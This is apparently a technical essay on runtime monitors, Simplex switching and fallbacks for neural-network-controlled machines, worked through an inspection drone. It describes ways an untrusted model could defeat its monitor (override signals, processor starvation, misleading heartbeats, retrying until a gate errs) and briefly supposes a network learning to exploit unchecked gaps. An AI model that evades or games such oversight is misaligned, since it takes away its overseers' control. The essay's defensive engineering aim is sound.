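When h is large, the network can do almost anything. As h shrinks, the rate at which it may fall also shrinks, and at zero it may not fall at all. For the drone, leaving aside delay and position error, a suitable choice is h = D − v²/(2b), where D is the distance to the line. This h is the distance that would remain after a full stop. With k equal to 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the network may accelerate freely at 60 metres from the line. At 40 metres it may accelerate by no more than 0.8 m/s². At 30 metres the drone must brake by at least 2.5 m/s², and at 22.5 metres it must brake fully.

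The monitor usually passes on the permitted command closest to the one the network requested. This gives smoother flight than a sudden switch, which can be jerky if the network keeps steering back to the edge. If h is valid, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the set. Engineers can check the inequality state by state instead of examining every possible flight. The guarantee applies to a system that follows the equations exactly and acts continuously, so a monitor that checks at intervals needs an extra margin.

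Finding a valid h is the hard part. One common method ignores the limits of the motors and brakes, so it can produce an h that is badly wrong. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their car, the resulting set included many states from which the car could not stay on the track. For the drone, the same method and setting limit the speed in metres per second to twice the distance from the line in metres. The drone could then fly at 15 m/s only 7.5 metres from the line. To keep obeying the rule, it would have to brake at 30 m/s², six times its maximum deceleration.

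Singletary and colleagues simulate the fallback instead of searching for a formula. A 10-gram computer on their drone calculates 400 times a second what would happen if the drone started braking to a hover. If the simulated drone slows almost to a standstill without leaving its permitted box, the real drone's current state is recoverable. As the margin shrinks, the computer mixes more of the fallback's command into the pilot's. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a virtual barrier at 104 km/h. The drone began braking 15 metres from the barrier and stopped 1.7 metres short of it.

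That is strong evidence that the method can run on a small, fast drone, but the distances do not apply to other machines. The racing drone slowed at about three times the acceleration of gravity, far more than the inspection drone's 5 m/s². The method also relies on an accurate simulation. In a free-fall test, the simulated drone fell about 10 km/h faster than the real one because the model left out air drag. This error was on the safe side, but overstating the motors' thrust would not be. Hobbs and colleagues add that longer forecasts can be more sensitive to noise, and that a simulation checked only at sample points could miss a brief excursion between them.

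**Proof of a hybrid model** covers both a computer's step-by-step decisions and the machine's continuous motion. In Mitsch and colleagues' basic model, the robot may brake at any time, stay still once it has stopped or, if the distance condition holds, accelerate fully along any permitted curve. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that no sequence of these choices leads to a collision. The software completed 85 per cent of the steps automatically, but people supplied the most important ones, including the invariant that the distance always exceeds v²/(2b).

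This proof holds for all positive values of braking and delay, whereas a grid calculation covers one set of numbers. But the proof is about a model, and Mitsch and colleagues claim that collisions can never occur only for a robot that "fits to the model". They therefore add a run-time check that compares successive readings and triggers a safe stop if the change between them doesn't fit the model. This check could detect weak brakes too late if the first hard stop were in an emergency. The inspection drone could instead measure its braking in a short test after each take-off, well away from the road.

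### Simple limits and permissive ones

The simplest limit for the drone is a fixed line 29.4 metres inside the boundary, where the monitor brakes the drone regardless of its speed. The monitor then needs only a position reading and one comparison, although the safety case must also show that the drone never exceeds 15 m/s. However, the drone can never photograph a roof in the strip between this line and the boundary, even at walking pace. The full formula reduces the required distance from the boundary to 6.2 metres at 5 m/s and 2.5 metres at 1 m/s, but the safety case must then rely on the speed reading as well.

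Engineers can also choose whether the monitor considers the drone's heading. A simpler monitor ignores it and applies the formula to the drone's total speed. This is safe because the drone cannot reach a line farther away than the distance it flies while stopping. Mitsch and colleagues mention the same simplification for robots on curved paths. But it also prevents the drone from flying quickly along the fence, where it may be in little danger of crossing. A monitor that considers heading would be more permissive, but its engineers would have to show that it also handles a sudden turn towards the road.

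The choice also affects how much computing the monitor needs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between limits that engineers calculate in advance, which take little computing to check but are conservative, and reachability calculations during operation, which are less conservative but need more computing. Calculations during operation also adapt more easily if the surroundings change. For a fixed boundary and a slow drone, the formula is probably enough. A vehicle moving among other vehicles may barely be able to operate if its limits are calculated in advance for the worst case.

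Neural networks can approximate reachability scores for systems with too many variables for a grid. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports strong safety in experiments with such approximations but states that they lack formal guarantees. An envelope argument that used them would rely on the network that judges whether the drone is safe instead of the network that flies it. Letting the flying network overrule the monitor when the flying network rates a manoeuvre as safe would be worse, because the case would then rely on the component it was meant to avoid relying on.

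Engineers can sometimes shorten the switching distance without making the monitor more complex. If better trials showed that the drone always brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the switching distance at full speed would fall from 29.4 to 25.3 metres, and only one number in the program would change.

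## Monitor, switch and fallback: what each must be shown to do

The drone's switching distance protects the road only if a program checks the drone's position against it in time, cuts off the network and applies the brakes. The usual design for this is Simplex, which pairs an advanced, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

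Simplex was first developed to let factories update their control software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants that kept outdated software because a faulty update could halt production. Running three copies of a program and taking a majority vote did not help, because two old copies would outvote even a good update to the third, while a buggy update to two copies would make the plant fail. Sha and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that the copies agree. Two controllers can back each other up if both meet the same basic requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the controller and inserted any bugs they liked. These changes could improve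 the balancing but not make it worse.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they let it reorder the list but not alter the items, check that the result is in order, and run the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. Often no check can establish that a steering command is correct, so Simplex instead accepts any command that leaves the machine in a state from which the simple controller can still recover.

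Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021). It calls the untrusted component the complex function and surrounds it with four kinds of assured component. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects one source of commands, and one or more recovery functions act as fallbacks. A human pilot can serve as the complex function or as a recovery function.

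### One control cycle

Suppose the drone is flying towards the line at a steady 15 m/s and its monitor runs ten times a second. As before, the figures are illustrative.

1. The input manager reads the position from the satellite receiver and the speed from a separate motion sensor. It checks that both readings are recent and that they fit together: at this speed, the position should have changed by 1.5 metres since the last cycle.
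2. The network requests a command, in this case to hold the present speed. It may base the request on camera images that the monitor never uses.
3. The monitor compares the measured distance to the line, 30.5 metres, with the switching distance of 29.4 metres. The network may keep control.
4. The switch passes the network's command to the motors.
5. A tenth of a second later, the measured distance is 29.0 metres. The monitor selects the fallback.
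6. The switch passes on the braking command. The fallback calculates this command in every cycle, so it is ready at once.

If the brakes take effect a tenth of a second after the last reading, the drone stops about 5 metres before the line by its own measurement and at least 3 metres before it in reality.

This monitor assumes that the network might accelerate as hard as possible before the next check. The basic algorithm from Hobbs and colleagues instead predicts the next state under the requested command, and passes the command on only if that state is recoverable. For a drone holding its speed, this would reduce the switching distance from 29.4 to 27.5 metres. The safety case would also have to show that the motors carry out exactly the command the monitor checked until the next check.

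Each part has its own claim to support:

| Part | Claim | Main evidence | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manager | The monitor receives recent readings within the stated error | Tests with frozen, delayed and false readings | A frozen reading passes as a new one |
| Monitor | It detects every approach to the limit in time | Proof or exhaustive tests of the rule, and worst-case timing | A flying condition that nobody considered |
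| Switch | The monitor can always cut off the network | Inspection of every route to the motors, and tests with the network's program overloaded | The network keeps control if the monitor stops |
| Fallback | It is available and safe from every state in which the monitor can engage it | Analysis, and trials from the worst permitted states | It needs a sensor that has just failed |
| Return of control | The network takes over only when it can do so safely | Analysis of the release rule, and trials with repeated interventions | Control passes rapidly back and forth |

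### Detecting the approach

Engineers can find conditions that nobody has considered by mapping what the monitor and the fallback cover. *ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of its working group, describes the procedure. Designers list the conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate, such as its range of speeds. For every point in that range, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, they must build it or forbid operation there. If a tailwind could push the drone to 17 m/s but the braking trials stopped at 15 m/s, the operator would need more trials or a lower wind limit.

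Designers often make a monitor wait for several bad readings before it acts, so that one faulty reading doesn't trigger the brakes. This wait should be counted in the total delay used to calculate the switching distance. If the drone's monitor needed three consecutive readings below the threshold, the total delay would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and the switching distance from 29.4 to 34.5 metres. An engineer who added the wait late in development, perhaps after complaints about false alarms, could easily forget to change the distance.

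Programmers also make mistakes when they turn a requirement into code. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues generate monitors from a formal language so that reviewers can trace each piece of code to its requirement. One requirement limits a sensor's bearing error to 0.8 degrees for aircraft more than 14 nautical miles away. The printed example has the comparison the wrong way round, so its alarm would sound for errors of up to 0.8 degrees and not for larger ones. A sample of the generated code also has misplaced brackets, so at a range of 10 kilometres it would give −1.53 radians instead of 0.04. Both are probably slips in a simplified illustration, and one test with a known error would reveal either. A reviewer who only followed the links between code and requirements could miss both, because the links are correct.

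### Taking control from the network

The switch must be the network's only route to the motors. Sha and colleagues likewise require their safety unit, the part that contains the simple controller, to handle all communication between the untrusted programs and the rest of the system. Otherwise, the unit can't confine those programs to safe operation.

The network can also block the monitor without sending any command, if the two share a processor. A bug might make the network use so much computing time that the monitor never runs. Sha and colleagues suggest either metering the untrusted program's use of the processor or giving the safety program a higher priority. Even with top priority, the monitor may have to wait for a lower-priority program to release something they share, such as a block of memory. If the monitor needs C milliseconds of computing in every period of P milliseconds, and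 may have to wait up to B milliseconds, it finishes on time only if

C + B ≤ P

A monitor that needs 10 milliseconds of processing in every 100 can therefore wait at most 90. A separate processor removes this problem. Sha also suggests building the simple controller directly into a programmable chip, where faults in an operating system cannot affect it.

Engineers must also decide what happens if the monitor stops. A common check is a "heartbeat", a signal that a working component sends at regular intervals. For the drone, a missing heartbeat should trigger the fallback, since nobody is on board to take over. When a pilot is present, it can be right to leave the fallback off. Auto GCAS, a system that automatically pulls fighter jets out of dives, must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a faulty navigation system, it might roll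 the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### A fallback that works when needed

The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha counts the second as simple because engineers had used those laws for over 25 years and understood them well. He adds that while the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the region where the second controller can keep it stable. The same condition applies to any fallback.

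Hovering is a safe fallback only if the drone can stay in one place, which requires knowing its position. If the monitor intervenes because the satellite receiver has failed, the drone may drift over the road in the wind. The safety case needs another fallback for that failure, such as an immediate landing.

A system with more than one fallback needs a rule for choosing between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first could pull up and then cross the boundary. Similarly, the drone's landing program must find a route to the pad that stays on the site, even if the battery runs low while the drone hovers by the fence.

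Some fallbacks only restrict the complex function's output. In the system that Torens and colleagues study, the complex function warns a pilot about nearby aircraft and suggests manoeuvres. When the monitor cannot confirm the data, the switch can withhold the advice or allow only part of it, such as horizontal manoeuvres. This works because the pilot can still fly the aircraft without the advice, whereas a drone flown by a network needs another controller when the network's output is withheld.

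The fallback does not always have to be a verified program. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unverified planner proposes escape routes and the monitor checks each one. If the planner fails to find a new safe route, the machine follows the last one that passed. The safety case then does not rely on the planner, but it relies more on the simulation that checks the routes and the controller that follows them. Each route must also end in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as a hover.

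### Giving control back

The simplest rule after an intervention is to return control to the network as soon as the monitor's condition holds again. In the example above, the drone would brake for about 1.2 seconds and slow to 9 m/s, at a measured distance of 13 metres from the line. The switching distance at that speed is also about 13 metres, so the network would regain control. If the drone sped up again, the monitor would brake again almost at once. Each handover would satisfy the formula, but the formula is valid only if the drone can always brake at 5 m/s² within 0.2 seconds. A drone tilting back and forth as control switches between the two controllers may not be able to do that.

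Hobbs and colleagues call this rule unlatched. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds, such as the system reaching a particular state or a person giving approval. For example, Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground ahead. The drone could stay under the fallback until it hovers.

Even from a hover, the network may fly badly at first if its internal record of the flight is out of date. Sha and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when replacing one controller with another in a running plant. They fed live data to the new controller, watched its output without using it, and waited for the output to settle before giving it control.

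If the network kept steering the drone toward the road, it would keep triggering the fallback. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treated repeated interventions in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was malfunctioning. It also allowed a terminal fallback, which keeps control until the flight ends. For example, the drone could land after the third intervention.

### Switching, correcting and shielding

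Switching leaves the network alone until the last moment and then replaces it completely. Two other designs intervene in individual commands.

**Minimal correction** changes a command only as much as safety requires, as the control barrier function in the previous section does. It intervenes earlier than the switching rule, but more gently. If the drone is 40 metres from the line and flying at 15 m/s, and the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the switching rule lets the command through unchanged, while the barrier function cuts it to 0.8 m/s².

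Engineers have to prove that obeying the correction rule keeps the drone in the recoverable set, and that from every state in the set, the motors can carry out at least one command that obeys the rule. The badly chosen barrier function that required braking at 30 m/s² fails the second requirement. A program searching for the closest permitted command would find none, so the drone would still need a fallback for that case.

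**Shielding**, as used here, means working out the permitted actions in advance. For a drone with five possible commands, engineers could divide distances up to 100 metres into half-metre steps and speeds up to 15 m/s into steps of 0.5 m/s. A table of every combination of distance, speed and command would have 30,000 entries, and a computer could check them all before the first flight. A permitted command has to be safe in the worst state its entry covers, so the program must round distances down and round speeds up. The table grows quickly with more variables, as reachability grids do.

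*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes between designs that alter an unsafe action after the learned controller has chosen it and designs that offer the controller only safe actions. Offering only safe actions avoids sudden corrections and lets the controller pick the best safe action, such as turning along the fence instead of braking. However, if the controller's own software applies the restriction, the safety case has to rely on that software. A separate gate should therefore check the chosen action against the table again. According to the paper, none of these methods can be used without a model of which actions are safe.

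The sources disagree about which design runs most smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate rapid switching with Simplex and present minimal correction as the solution. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists the same jerky behaviour as a drawback of safety filters, and recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power. Smoothness probably depends on the implementation, so trials on the actual machine are a better guide than a general ranking. For the drone, switching has the advantage that its rule is one formula and its fallback is one manoeuvre. Designers can also combine the methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests restricting individual actions for small violations and switching to the safe controller for more serious ones.

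### Watching the machine or watching the model

All the monitors so far watch the state of the machine. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one that watches the complex function directly. For a neural network, this often means checking how confident the network is, or whether its input looks unlike its training data.

The safety claim can rest on a state monitor because the monitor does not have to identify why the network is failing. It can measure a drone's position and speed as the drone heads for the road, whether the cause is snow, a bug or a deliberate attack. A confidence monitor has to infer danger from signs inside the network, and a network can report high confidence in a wrong answer. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, add that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. Some failures also occur on inputs that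 look familiar, and engineers can hardly specify a monitor for problems they do not know about.

Evidence for such a monitor is therefore usually statistical. Suppose the network misjudges one approach in 1,000, and the confidence monitor flags 99 per cent of the misjudgements in tests. If later flights resemble the tests, the network will misjudge about one approach in 100,000 without a warning. Both figures may be wrong in fog, which the tests did not include. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* likewise says that thresholds set by testing are useful for deciding when to intervene but are not formal guarantees.

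Confidence monitors are still worth having. The drone could slow down whenever its network's measured confidence is low, which would reduce how often the state monitor has to brake. If the confidence monitor missed a problem, the boundary claim would still hold. No simple state monitor exists for the hazard of hitting a roofer, and a confidence monitor may be part of the best evidence available. The safety case should then present the confidence monitor as reducing risk by an estimated amount.

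A monitor can sometimes measure the conditions that make a network perform badly. If a network works badly in poor light, a separate light sensor can trigger the switch to stop using the network. Fenn and colleagues accept that this may add confidence, provided engineers understand well enough which conditions degrade the network.

### How much rigour each part needs

Safety standards let engineers concentrate their effort on the monitor and the fallback. In aviation, the worst effect of a function's failure determines its development assurance level: A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. The level sets how rigorously engineers must specify, build and check the function. It is not an estimate of how often the function will fail.

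The monitor, the switch and the fallback each need the level that the function would have needed without them. If the function requires level A, all three must be at level A, though the model may have a lower level. Sha gives an example from conventional flight control, in which guidance software at level C steers an autopilot at level A. Torens and colleagues mention a design with a level C monitor over two different components at level D.

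The ASTM standard describes the complex function as unassured, which might suggest that the model needs no rigour at all. Fenn and colleagues read aviation's wider rules more strictly. With level A parts around it, an AI function must still reach at least level C, and three conditions apply:

- Engineers may take the reduction only once. If they have already lowered the level because of a backup elsewhere in the aircraft, they cannot lower it again for the monitor.
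- The monitor must correctly detect all failure conditions of the AI function in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the AI function may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think separating the components could satisfy the last condition, but doubt that engineers can meet the level C requirement or the detection condition for AI functions. Detection looks more achievable for the drone's boundary than for perception in general, because any network failure that threatens the boundary must show up in the drone's movement. Level C remains a problem because the usual process assumes that people wrote the software from detailed requirements. According to *GURU* (2026), the aerospace bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard for learned components.

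Cars follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Its integrity levels run the other way, from A for the least demanding to D for the most, with a category below A called QM that requires only ordinary quality management. The standard's decomposition rules let engineers split a level D requirement between two independent elements as C and A, B and B, or D and QM. The last split suits an envelope argument, with the monitor and fallback at D and the model at QM. On paper, this places fewer demands on a car's model than Fenn and colleagues' reading places on an aircraft's. However, the split does not relax the targets for random hardware failures, and the model's level rises if the safety case relies on it for any other hazard.

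Aviation rules and ISO 26262, the automotive standard, both require independence between the redundant parts before the model can have a lower assurance level. In aviation, engineers must account for common causes that could make those parts fail together. ISO 26262 requires an analysis showing that no failure can spread from one element to the other and that no single cause can make both fail. Two copies of the same program would not qualify, because they contain the same bugs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce shared failures.

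Fenn and colleagues describe the temptation to give the monitor data that the AI function's own software has already cleaned up. This can make the monitor less independent, and that software then needs the same assurance level as the monitor. If the drone's monitor got the drone's position from the network's processing program, a bug there could mislead both the network and the monitor, and the safety case would have to support the whole program to the monitor's standard. If the monitor is connected directly to the receiver, the safety case doesn't have to rely on that program, although the network and the monitor still share the receiver.

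## Testing the claim that no model behaviour can break the limits

The drone's fifth claim is that no command or sequence of commands from the network can block the monitor, mislead it or take away the brakes. Engineers can try to refute this in a simulator by replacing the network with a program that always accelerates towards the road, much as Sha and colleagues let an audience put bugs into their pendulum controller. If the simulated drone crosses the line, the claim is false. Even if it never does, countless sequences remain untried, so the main support for the claim has to come from the design. How much the design must withstand depends on what people mean by a model misbehaving.

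### Three meanings of misbehaviour

A random error happens by chance and independently of earlier ones, as when a network misjudges one approach in a thousand. A systematic error happens whenever certain conditions hold. For example, a network that mistakes a snow-covered road for a flat roof will probably do so on every snowy day. Worst-case behaviour is the sequence of outputs that would do the most harm, chosen with full knowledge of the design.

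Suppose a flaw in the drone's monitor makes it take half a second to restart after returning control to the network, and it checks nothing during that time. The switching distance allows for a delay of only 0.2 seconds. If the monitor intervenes once every ten flight hours, these gaps make up about 14 millionths of the flying time, so a random error will rarely occur during one.

Suppose the network's internal record of the flight is always out of date when it regains control, so it makes the aircraft surge forward each time. The error would then occur after every intervention, in the gap before the monitor resumes checking. In the worst case, the network would trigger interventions to create more of these gaps. An engineer who considered only random errors might accept the gap as negligible, but it is easily closed by having the monitor keep checking while it hands control back.

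### The worst-case thought experiment

In *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black recommend a thought experiment in which the reviewer assumes that the untrusted part of the system "maliciously attempts to compromise safety in the worst way possible" and knows every detail of the design. The untrusted part includes the software and any sensors and actuators that engineers have classed as irrelevant to safety. If this part could still cause harm, it is safety-relevant, and its developers must build it to a high standard that matches the risk. Anyone who argues that the harm is unlikely in practice needs strong evidence.

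The thought experiment is part of *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019), which collects mistakes the three had seen in numerous safety cases, mainly for self-driving vehicles. Developers can rarely build a neural network to the required standard, so when the answer is yes, they usually have to change the design around the network.

Assessors use a similar test for ordinary aircraft software, where nobody suspects malice. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* presents a definition from CAST-2, a paper by certification authorities. The definition, which does not mention motives or probabilities, counts one component as safely protected from another if "any behavior" of the second has no effect on the safety properties of the first.

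Accidents can have the same effects as sabotage. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, gives the example of the spacecraft Phobos I, which failed when a keyboard buffer overflowed into memory belonging to a critical flight-control function. A list of the keyboard program's likely failures would be unlikely to include interference with flight control. Rushby adds that a malfunction is often more serious than a loss of function.

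The worst-case assumption also requires less knowledge of the model. Engineers need an error rate and a reason to think errors are independent if they assume random errors, or a list of the conditions that cause errors if they assume systematic ones. They seldom have this information for a neural network. Under the worst-case assumption, they only have to work out what the network's outputs can affect.

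Training might even lead a network to exploit a gap that nobody expected it to find. If developers train the drone's network with the flawed monitor running and reward it for finishing quickly, flying fast during the unchecked half-seconds may earn a higher score.

Finally, the test guards against wishful judgements about what is realistic. *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* (2019) gives the example of a safety case that dismisses lightning strikes on moving vehicles as unrealistic, even though such strikes have happened. The risk analysis has to include a strike, even though the vehicle doesn't have to keep driving after one.

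A yes answer shows that the safety case relies on the network behaving well. The system is not necessarily dangerous, since the network may behave well for years.

### Dependencies that the test exposes

A reviewer can apply the test by listing every connection between the network and the rest of the drone, including shared hardware, and asking what the worst signal through each could do.

The most direct problem is a model that can override the monitor. Designers often create this flaw when trying to make the system more useful. A simple monitor keeps a wide margin around obstacles, so it may keep a vehicle out of an alley it could just fit through. If the designers let the planning software send the monitor a signal that a manoeuvre is safe, a fault in that software can disable the protection. Removing the override fixes this, but the designers must then either accept that the vehicle cannot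 use the alley or build a more precise monitor and assure all the extra code to the same standard as the rest of the monitor.

An override can also switch a safeguard off. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was engaged. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise one system's braking commands over the other's.

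Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber relied on a human operator, who was looking down until about a second before impact. Nobody had designed Volvo's braking as a monitor for Uber's software, but the thought experiment would still have shown that engaging the automated system removed an independent safeguard.

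After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and kept the Volvo's braking active. The companies also agreed on which system takes priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command emergency braking. A reviewer would need to check this rule because a weaker command from the automated system might replace a stronger one from the Volvo's own system.

The monitor may also depend on data from the model. Wan and colleagues distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones. If the gate permits only those suggested commands that are already on its own certified list, the network's suggestions can only shorten the list. But if the gate skips a check whenever the network reports high confidence, a worst-case network will always report high confidence. The fix is to let information from the model make the monitor stricter but never more lenient.

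Sensor wiring can create a similar problem. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) examines electronic throttle controls in which the accelerator pedal sent two position signals through the same input block on one chip. A fault there could corrupt both signals without either processor detecting it. Giving each processor its own input would let them compare readings and detect a mismatch. Koopman was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Toyota, which disputes that the system is flawed. A NASA investigation found no "smoking gun", though Koopman points out that it did not clear the system either. A shared input is a weakness regardless of what caused any particular crash.

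If the model and the monitor share a computer, a fault in the model's program can overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time. Rushby's benchmark is that a shared computer should contain faults as well as an ideal system in which each function has its own processor and dedicated lines connect them. Memory-management hardware can check every attempt to read or write memory, and a small operating-system kernel can control that hardware, but the safety case must then cover both. Rushby warns that one flipped bit in the memory-management hardware could make one program write repeatedly into another's memory.

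Even an emergency stop button may depend on the computer that runs the model. *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* describes a design in which the button is only an input to the main autonomy computer, so a fault in that computer can prevent a person from stopping the vehicle. The button should instead act through an independent mechanism.

The voltage may also drop and restart the monitor in flight if the network's processor overloads the drone's electrical supply. Giving the monitor a protected supply fixes this. The brakes draw on the main battery, which the network can drain by flying hard, so the monitor must land the drone before the charge falls below the lowest level used in the braking trials.

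### A heartbeat from a failed computer

A model can keep producing output when it fails, although designers sometimes assume it will stop. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* describes a faulty argument in which a safety layer takes over if the autonomy software detects its own fault or if its heartbeat signal stops. But a timer in the autonomy computer may generate the heartbeat. The timer can keep running after much of the software has crashed, or while the software is calculating dangerous commands, in which case the safety layer never takes over.

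Koopman describes a similar weakness in the Toyota throttle controls. They had a watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer unless it receives a regular signal. A hardware timer routine sent this signal, so the watchdog could not detect that major parts of the software had stopped. One of those parts, called Task X at the trial, calculated the throttle angle and contained most of the failsafes, so a single failure could disable both.

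A better heartbeat requires every essential task to report that it has run, and a separate unit to act if any report is missing. The timeout must also be short enough for the system to stay safe until that unit acts. This catches more crashes, but it can't catch software that runs on schedule and gives wrong answers. A self-test has a similar limit, because passing it shows at best that the software works as designed. The complete fix is to monitor the drone's movement, as its boundary monitor already does.

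### Why repeated proposals weaken a check

Even with no faulty connections, the check itself may be weak. Suppose the drone has a planner that proposes whole routes, and a gate that tests each route in simulated flights with random winds. The gate wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe routes. When it rejects a route, the planner proposes another. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that the gate admits at least one in k tries is

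1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a gate wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal with probability 0.05 and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Wan and colleagues stress that this can happen without anyone intending it, because planners routinely retry after a rejection. If the gate errs on either every try or none, the probability stays at 0.05. If no two errors ever occur together, it is 0.50 after 10 tries and reaches 1 after 20. The error rate for single proposals therefore does not give the error rate for the whole system.

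*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a related effect in language models that retry coding tasks when the tests that check their code can miss subtle bugs. When wrong answers were penalised, further attempts soon helped less and could make the overall result worse. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder ones that remained, an accepted answer was more likely to be wrong.

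*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies mathematical problems, gives a formula for this:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p) × ε / ρ

Here p is the chance that an attempt is correct, ε is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and ρ is the share of all attempts that it accepts. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If half of all attempts pass, about 5 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If only one in eight passes, about 37 per cent are wrong. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found more errors on problems that had needed more attempts. Similarly, if the drone's gate accepts a route after a long run of rejections, there may be no safe route and the gate may have accepted an unsafe one by mistake.

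*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating the check on the same proposal from drawing new proposals. If the gate tests one unsafe route nine times and goes by the majority, its error rate falls from 5 per cent to about 1 in 30,000, provided the errors are independent. But if the simulator understates the wind, all nine tests may give the same wrong answer. The paper similarly notes that learned judges' repeated agreement does not show that they are sound.

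### Certifying the whole set of actions

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose that the gate certify a set of permitted actions at once. The gate computes the set from its own readings, and the model may choose any action in it. Any other proposal engages the fallback. An action is viable if it keeps to the safety rule and leaves the fallback available. The gate makes a setwise error if its set includes even one action that is not viable in the system's true state.

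For the drone, the gate could permit only commands that are viable from every position within 2 metres of the measured one. Assuming everything else is right, the set is sound whenever the position error is at most 2 metres. If a planner makes 50 proposals from this set, all of them depend on the same position reading, so the planner does not get 50 chances to exploit an error in the gate.

Wan and colleagues' theorem first covers a single decision by the worst possible model, which has access to the true state, the noise in the readings and the permitted set. The probability that this model executes a non-viable action equals the probability of a setwise error. If the permitted set contains any non-viable action, the model selects one. Otherwise, the gate either admits a viable action or engages the fallback.

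The theorem then gives a bound for a run of T decisions:

P(the system ever breaks the safety rule) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + η

Each r is an upper limit on the probability of a setwise error at one decision, whatever has happened before. The last term, η, is the residual design risk, the chance that the design-stage guarantee fails, for example because the fallback doesn't work as the analysis assumed. If there is no setwise error and the guarantee holds, every step is either a viable action or a safe use of the fallback, so the system keeps to the rule. The probability of breaking the rule is therefore at most the sum of the r terms and η, none of which refers to the model.

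The bound requires a no-bypass condition. A proposal may reach the actuators only if it is in the permitted set, and the model must have no other route to them. The model must also not influence the set in a way that weakens the guarantee. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model can write directly to the motors, the worst model can execute a non-viable command with at least 1 per cent probability, however good the gate is.

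The theorem assumes that the safety rule covers every hazard, that the fallback works and that the particular design has no bypass. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence. The theorem does not prove that a system with a weaker gate is unsafe, since an action that lacks a certificate may be harmless, and a good model may never choose a harmful one. It also does not guarantee that a useful gate exists, because situations that require different decisions may produce the same readings. The theorem covers only a single gate, so engineers would have to rework the calculation for a drone with separate gates for its motors and its cargo release.

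### Stopping the risk from adding up

Even a very small risk per decision can produce a weak bound. At ten decisions a second, the drone makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. With a risk of at most 10⁻⁶ each, the bound is

36,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.036

for one hour, plus η. After about 28 hours the sum exceeds 1 and no longer limits anything. The true risk may be much lower, particularly if errors come in long bursts. If the decisions fail independently, however, the chance of at least one setwise error in an hour is about 0.035, almost as high as the bound.

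Wan and colleagues avoid this accumulation by separating errors in the estimated state from errors in the check. A check that relies on random simulations can err at each decision. A deterministic check instead applies fixed rules, such as the drone's switching formula or a table of permitted commands. If engineers prove that these rules allow only viable actions for every state within the stated error of the estimate, the check adds no random risk.

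Engineers can then bound the probability that the estimate ever goes outside its stated error during the whole run. If this probability is at most Γ, the total becomes

P(the system ever breaks the safety rule) ≤ Γ + η

Suppose engineers can show that the chance of the drone's position error exceeding 2 metres at some point during a one-hour flight is at most 10⁻⁵. The bound for that hour is then 10⁻⁵ + η instead of 0.036 + η. The bound is lower partly because it counts a lasting error only once. If signals reflected from a tall building distort the position for 30 seconds, a calculation based on separate decisions counts the problem 300 times.

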